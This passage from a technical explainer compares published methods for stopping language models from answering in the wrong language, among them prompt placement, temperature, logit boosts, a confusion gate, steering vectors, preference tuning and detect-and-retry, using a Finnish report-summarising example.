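| Korean | 99.6% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Thai | 99.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The position of the instruction matters as well. Command R passed about 85% of the benchmark's prompts when the language instruction stood alone at the start or end, but 69% when it was part of another sentence, as in "Write an essay in Korean". For the groundwater report, the librarian could put these lines after the text:

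```text
Copy the title exactly as the report prints it. Do not translate it.

Write the summary in English. Keep the names of places and
organisations as they appear in the report.
```

Telling a model which language to answer in is much more reliable than explaining how to work it out. Oh and colleagues gave models a rule for choosing the language of mixed prompts. On English questions with Korean phrases, the rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate from 21.7% to 96.5% and GPT-5.1's from 24.4% to 41.5%, but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75.2% to 26.0%. Adding four examples cut GPT-5.1's rate to 16.7% and Qwen 2.5's to 2.7%.

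Examples help most with models without instruction tuning. The base version of Command R passed 1.1% of the cross-lingual prompts with no examples, 90.7% with one and 95.0% with five. For the instruction-tuned version, one example raised the cross-lingual rate from 68.1% to 82.9% but lowered the monolingual rate from 98.6% to 68.3%. These examples were in languages other than the one the model had to use, which may have misled it.

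A lower temperature helps when the wrong-language token is one of several less likely candidates. For Command R, the average word-level pass rate was 86.5% at a temperature of 1 and 97.2% at 0. Japanese improved the most, from 74.5% to 96.9%. Changing the size of the nucleus had a much smaller effect. Adjusting these settings takes no extra computation, but the Qwen3-8B results show that it can't fix a model whose most likely token is in the wrong language.

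### Raising or blocking scores

Ukarapol and colleagues add a fixed amount, α, to the logit of every token in the right script, and to numbers, punctuation and the token that ends the response. This multiplies the combined odds of these tokens by *e*<sup>α</sup>. If their total probability is 40%, for example, an α of 3 raises it to about 93%. Their probabilities relative to one another stay the same.

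The basic version had no measurable effect on speed. An adaptive version adds the boost only if the best token in the right script and the best one outside it have similar probabilities, so the model can still write a foreign name when that name is much more probable. This version was about as accurate but 27% slower, at 838 tokens per second instead of 1,146. With both versions, the quality of the summaries stayed about the same or improved slightly.

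The Language Confusion Gate is a small network that blocks tokens in the wrong script. Before each token, it uses the model's internal state to predict which of four token groups may come next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and everything else. If the likely candidates include Chinese or Latin tokens that the gate doesn't allow, the software masks them.

Several rules limit the damage from a wrong prediction. The gate never blocks symbols or the "everything else" group, and it does nothing if the model's strongest candidates include no token from a group it allows. It always permits the script of the previous word. This keeps a legitimate foreign phrase intact, but the gate has to catch the first wrong token because it won't stop the ones that follow.

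Zhang and colleagues trained the gate on about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages. To get the targets, they divided each token's score by the length of its vector, which removes the bias described above, and then drew from the model's own top candidates. Training the gate for the largest model took about 12 hours on two A100 processors.

| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese, without the gate | With it | Stray Latin letters, without the gate | With it |
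|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Translation quality did not fall, but Qwen3-8B did slightly worse on programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew, solving 84.4% within ten attempts, down from 86.7%. By comparison, a prompt that warned Qwen3-8B about language confusion and gave an example reduced stray Chinese and Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

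The gate would not help with the Finnish report, because Finnish and English both use Latin letters. Raising scores has the same weakness. Ukarapol and colleagues acknowledge that identifying tokens by script works less well for languages that share the Latin alphabet.

### Steering with language vectors

Steering changes the model's internal state instead of its final scores, so it can separate languages that share a script. Sterz and colleagues fed the same sentences to a model in many languages and averaged its internal states for each one. Since the sentences mean the same thing, the average across all the languages should represent their content. Subtracting it from the average for one language leaves a vector for the language itself, *r*. To turn a German request into a French reply, they add the French vector and subtract the German one at every layer:

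$$\hat h = h + \alpha \, \frac{r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{source}}}{\lVert r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{source}} \rVert}$$

The number α sets the strength. The table shows the line-level pass rates when the prompt asks for a reply in another language.

| Model | English prompts, before | After | Other prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.0% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 93.7% |
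| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3% | 95.2% | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.8% | 94.5% | 35.7% | 76.1% |

The paper's title claims steering works "without sacrificing task performance", but the evidence is mixed. On the non-English prompts, Llama's share of correct answers rose from 16.6% to 25.4%, counting only answers in the requested language. The number of answers in that language rose proportionally more, so the share of those that were correct fell from roughly half to about 27%. The extra answers may have been to harder questions, or the steering may have reduced accuracy. A version with a small trained component got 40.6% correct. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, but the model only had to output the letter of an option, so the result is weak evidence about its writing. In one of the paper's examples, the steered French answer is correct but ungrammatical.

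Steering also works on more recent models. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and Granite 4.1. At one layer of Qwen 3.5 2B, a push along the language direction raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. The best layers to steer varied with the model, the languages and the direction of the change, and strong pushes in late layers often produced repetitive text. Steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it.

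The method therefore needs tuning for each model. It also requires access to the model's internal state, which commercial services don't normally provide.

### Training against the wrong language

Preference tuning shows a model pairs of responses and trains it to favour one. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) pairs Korean answers with rejected ones that are entirely in English or mix in English or Chinese words. It uses ORPO, which learns from good examples and from the pairs at the same time. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ORPO matched the gate on Llama 3.1 8B but did much worse on Qwen3-8B. It also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 61.4% to 57.3%.

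Oh and colleagues used a related method, DPO, to train OLMo 3.1 on 1,079 pairs for mixed-language prompts. On English questions with Korean phrases, the pass rate rose by eight or nine percentage points (the paper's table and text differ slightly). The training also helped with Chinese phrases, though it had not included any. But the pass rate fell from 47.9% to 43.8% on English instructions about a Korean text, the closest match to the librarian's request.

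These methods judge a whole response at once, so a single foreign word can count against many good ones. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, train only on the confusion point. Their method works in four steps:

1. Let the model answer a prompt, and find the first token in the wrong language.
2. Take the 16 most likely candidates for that position.
3. Continue each candidate for three more tokens to see whether it produces wrong-language text, and assign a reward accordingly.
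4. Adjust the model to make the bad candidates less likely and the good ones more likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the candidate's probability, *p<sub>i</sub>*, and its reward, *R<sub>i</sub>*:

$$A_i = \frac{p_i (R_i - \mu)}{\sum_j \left| p_j (R_j - \mu) \right|}$$

Here μ is the average reward, weighted by probability. Suppose the candidates are a wrong-language token with probability 0.5 and reward 0, and two right-language tokens with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, each with reward 1. Then μ is 0.5, and the adjustments are −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The more likely of the two right-language tokens gets the larger increase, which helps preserve the model's original preference between them.

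The researchers compared the methods on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They ran the test twice, first ignoring English words in the output and then treating them all as errors. A "clean" response has no words in the wrong language.

| Training | Clean responses, English ignored | Accuracy | Clean responses, English penalised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
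| None | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

When English words were ignored, TLPO removed foreign words about as well as supervised fine-tuning did, and it reduced accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 7.6. The share of clean responses rose by only 2.5 points, because these models seldom used a third language to begin with. The experiments ran on eight H100 processors, so this remedy suits a company that trains models rather than a library that uses one.

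Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, often mixed languages during training, and that rewarding it for using one language measurably lowered its performance.

### Detecting the language and trying again

A program can instead check the language of the finished text and repeat the request if the language is wrong. This works with any commercial model and needs an extra call only when the check fails. If each attempt at a summary independently had a 5% chance of being in the wrong language, about 0.25% of summaries would still be wrong after one retry.

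Many of these errors are systematic, though. A model that replies in Finnish because most of the prompt is in Finnish will probably do so again. A retry should therefore change the prompt, for example by adding "Write the summary in English" at the end if the first version didn't specify a language.

Language detection is also unreliable on short text. Marchisio and colleagues apply fastText only to lines of more than four words, which would exclude a three-word title such as "Pohjaveden korkeus Hämeessä" ("Groundwater level in Häme"). Checking the script would distinguish a Korean title from an English one, but Finnish and English use the same script. For fields that the model should copy, such as the title, searching the PDF for the exact words is a better test. Language detection is more useful for the summary, which the model writes itself.

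False alarms may outnumber real errors when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries are in the wrong language, and the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 3% of the others. It will flag 19 bad summaries and about 29 good ones. Regenerating a good summary does little harm, but if Finnish place names caused the false alarm, the new version will probably trigger it too. The program should stop after one or two retries and send the record to a person.

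### What strict enforcement breaks

Correct text often contains words from another language. An English summary may have to name Hyvinkää or a Finnish ministry, and a Korean explanation of a program has to include code. Technical terms such as "Python" keep their English form in most languages. Some users also mix languages on purpose, or ask about a phrase in a language they are learning.

Even a gate designed to allow for this blocks some legitimate words. Zhang and colleagues collected translations in which people had judged Qwen3-8B's use of English natural, and the gate allowed the English in 86.7% of them. On sentences whose reference translations sometimes contain Latin letters, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with such letters from 46.3% to 25.9%. The right share is unclear, since 38.4% of the reference translations contained Latin letters, compared with 23.3% of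 Claude Sonnet 4's translations.

The loss of accuracy is clearer in TLPO's second test, where penalising all English lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 0.3 when English was allowed. Choo and colleagues think that suppressing English distorts the model's knowledge, because so much of that knowledge and the model's reasoning depends on English.

In the librarian's system, forcing the whole record into English would make the model more likely to translate the title. It would also break the check that matches each value to a quotation, because the quotations have to stay in Finnish. Similarly, allowing only Cyrillic letters in a Russian report would block the English keys of the JSON format.

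Setting the language separately for each field would be better. Software that enforces a schema already tracks which field the model is writing, so it could raise the scores of English tokens in the summary and leave them unchanged in the title and quotations. None of these studies tested such a system.

### Why masking suits this problem better than fabrication

Masking makes fabrication worse when a schema has no escape value. In the earlier example, it removed a refusal and left only invented moods. In language confusion, however, the tokens that remain after masking usually include a good one, so the gate could block most stray characters in Qwen3-8B's translations without making the translations worse.

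The 99.29% figure means that the top three words nearly always included one in the right language, though not necessarily the correct word. Masking can therefore replace a wrong-language mistake with a mistake in the right language, and it doesn't correct a false date in a fluent English summary.

Wrong-language tokens are also easier to block than invented dates because software can often recognise them by their letters. A Chinese character is out of place in a Hebrew sentence, but "2021" looks the same whether it comes from the report or the model invented it. To block an invented date, the software would first have to determine that the report has none, which is what the librarian asked the model to find out.

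Finnish and English fall between these cases. The model probably ranks a continuation in the right language near the top, but the two languages share an alphabet and many of the word fragments used as tokens. Until someone builds a gate that can distinguish them, the librarian's best options are to name each field's language in the prompt, search the PDF for the title, and check the summary's language.
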